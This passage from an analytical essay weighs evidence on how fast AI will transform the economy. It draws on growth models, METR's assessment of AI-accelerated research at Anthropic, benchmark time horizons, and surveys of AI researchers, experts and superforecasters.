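| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
| *GATE* | Growth that comes to depend on building chips and equipment | Enough computing power automates every task |
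| Acemoglu | At most 0.66% more productivity over ten years | AI affects few tasks and saves a modest amount on each |

Each of these models uses a historical average, a function of computing power or a fixed list of tasks in place of a measured rate at which AI acquires expertise in different fields.

Checking AI's work could also be the last weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining human oversight will limit growth. If staffing stayed fixed, a final 1% of tasks would cap output at 100 times its present level with an elasticity of 0.5, and at about seven times with an elasticity of 0.3. A hundredfold increase would still be far larger than anything the industrial revolution achieved in its first century, so a permanent weak link does not rule out transformative AI.

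### Automating AI research

Many people who expect rapid change think that AI will get around these limits by improving itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI research consists largely of programming and of experiments that give quick results, so AI can learn to do it early.
2. Automated researchers will make AI progress much faster.
3. Some of that progress will produce systems that learn more from less data and practice.
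4. Such systems will need less effort to master each remaining field, including fields that developers have neglected.

On this view, today's models need training in each field, but future models will not. If that is right, the present gaps between fields are weak evidence of how long those gaps will last.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on the second step. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

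METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

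The size of the effect is uncertain. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Points on the index also have no fixed value, so twice as many points a year need not mean twice the gain in useful ability. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check METR's main reasons for crediting AI.

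In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a METR employee who had not seen the redacted parts works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be:

- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and the other, computing power, has not sped up. Doubling overall progress therefore requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because of the uncertainty.
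- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is one, a given speed-up needs the square of that increase in labour, or about 4 to 9 times as much.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the present requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which is close. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain.

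The value of σ matters a great deal here too. If it were one half, with labour and computing power equally important, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of improvement in algorithms. A pace 2.5 times as fast would rule out that combination. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven growth, similarly writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the speed-up contradicts strong versions of the bottleneck view. At METR's lower figure of 1.4, however, algorithms would need to have improved only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which strong complementarity would still allow.

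Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress will keep accelerating after that, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the well-known AI 2027 scenario, responded more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that developers don't deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

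Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending the gains reported by staff gives mid-2028, and the full model gives February 2027 when restricted to match METR's estimate. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data about the same company over the same few months.

### What faster research doesn't supply

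The forecast for white-collar work depends on all four steps of the argument, but METR's assessment mainly supports the second. Faster research does not by itself create records of what skilled people do, or make slow results arrive sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data as a possible bottleneck on AI improving itself, along with human labour and computing power.

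Suppose a developer needs ten years to master a field: two years of research, plus two rounds of real-world results that take four years each. Making the research ten times faster cuts the total to 8.2 years. If the research also produces a better learner that needs only one round of results, the total falls to 4.2 years. In fields like this, learning from fewer rounds of results saves far more time than speeding up research, and an index of scores on well-specified tasks doesn't measure that ability.

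A better learner might need no new rounds where useful records already exist, so the counterargument is weaker for established professions with decades of records.

Extrapolations may also overstate AI progress at the companies that use it most. Naam found an even larger gap between benchmarks and internal records at Google than the one described above at OpenAI. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 41 times as long as those Google measured on its internal work. The original AI 2027 scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those measured at either company.

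Naam's reconstruction gives the leading models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Much of that gap seems to come from the extrapolation. In November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, which would be only about five hours at 80% if the usual slope still holds.

Using an 80% success threshold also makes the gap look larger. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible for any agent, for example because it lacks access to the right files, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The gap is smaller at around 50% success. OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. At that success rate, the tasks agents can complete are about ten times shorter in real work than on METR's benchmarks.

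Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is well ahead, or if AI has sped up research mainly through the many short tasks it already does reliably. A company can gain a lot from agents that do 12-minute tasks well, even if those agents can't replace its researchers.

### What AI researchers expect

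In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, asking 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people. It asked some when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 but, strangely, of the second only by 2116.

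An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be about the same. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. The wording may explain some of it. People asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job may remind people of tacit knowledge and responsibility, which are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task".

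This would mean that AI researchers give much later dates when they think about fields one at a time. It doesn't show which answer is better, because someone who pictures a surgeon may notice real obstacles or may fail to imagine how a machine would do the job. The answers are also unstable. The dates in the previous year's survey were 2060 and 2164, so they moved by 13 and 48 years in one year. Both surveys took place before models could do most of what the recent tests measure.

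The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more frequent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and also includes skilled forecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast these will come. In the first round, the typical expert expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the car, and gave a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the industrial revolution.

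For one of the panel's best-known results, the institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that each one matched reality best. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose the fastest. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two measures differ because someone who is sure that the fast scenario won't happen could still expect about a quarter of the panel to think it has.

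The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round, which repeated the earlier question about 2040. The round also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive and what might enable or block it. Repeating a question to the same people shows how much their opinions follow the latest AI models.

The tenth round asked about benefits if AI progresses rapidly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. Medicine has some of the slowest feedback of any field, so these forecasters evidently don't think slow results will cancel out the gains from faster research. But because the question assumed rapid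 progress, their answers are not evidence that it will happen.

### Specialists and skilled generalists

The accuracy of a survey forecast depends on how well the respondents can predict. AI researchers know what models can do and what developers plan to try next. But knowing a subject does not make someone good at predicting it, as Tetlock found with political experts.

Superforecasters are the alternative to domain experts. The title went each year to the most accurate 2% of participants in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Tournaments of this kind use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

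Superforecasters have practised on hundreds of questions with clear answers, most of which were resolved within about a year. They therefore meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgement, at least for short-range questions about world affairs. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to forecasting AI.

The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast dangers to humanity and try to persuade one another. They also answered short-range questions, including some about AI. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the first accuracy results.

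Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about progress by 2025, experts gave an average chance of about 25% to what happened, and superforecasters about 10%. Three of the questions concerned standard benchmarks. The fourth was whether AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Experts gave that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

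The experts did better on all four, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Progress on the four was closely related, so each group may have repeated the same mistake on all of them. The tournament also ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when much less was known about how well larger language models would work. Across all subjects scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

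One plausible explanation for the superforecasters' larger errors is that their habits come from forecasting politics. Most governments survive the year and most crises don't become wars, so a political forecaster does well by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. That habit leads to large errors when a quantity doubles several times a year. If so, this is a case of the negative transfer that psychologists have found in chess players and accountants.

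People who forecast AI for a living have also made large errors, in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, and later raised the figure to 75%. They then underestimated the speed-up they now infer from METR's assessment. Three months before that assessment, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

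According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, too, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Revisions have been large as well as frequent. In about three months, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), partly because he had cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Frequent revision is sensible when new evidence keeps arriving, but a forecast date that can move by more than a year in a single quarter is only a rough guide, and half of that shift could come from changing an assumption that nobody can test yet.

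AI may eventually forecast better than humans. In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-4 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, had 0.101 (lower is better). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes some of the more excited accounts of this progress. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that superforecasters working with AI will do better than either alone.

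These records justify trusting specialists more than generalists only on how well models will score on tests in the next few years. Even there, a forecaster should allow for much faster progress than either group expected in 2022. Forecasters should not shift every other forecast in the same direction. A high score on a mathematics contest is weak evidence of how soon hospitals or building firms will change, and nobody has yet scored a large set of forecasts about AI's effect on the economy. AI specialists usually have no special knowledge of those fields, and superforecasters have had no more practice than anyone else at predicting a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
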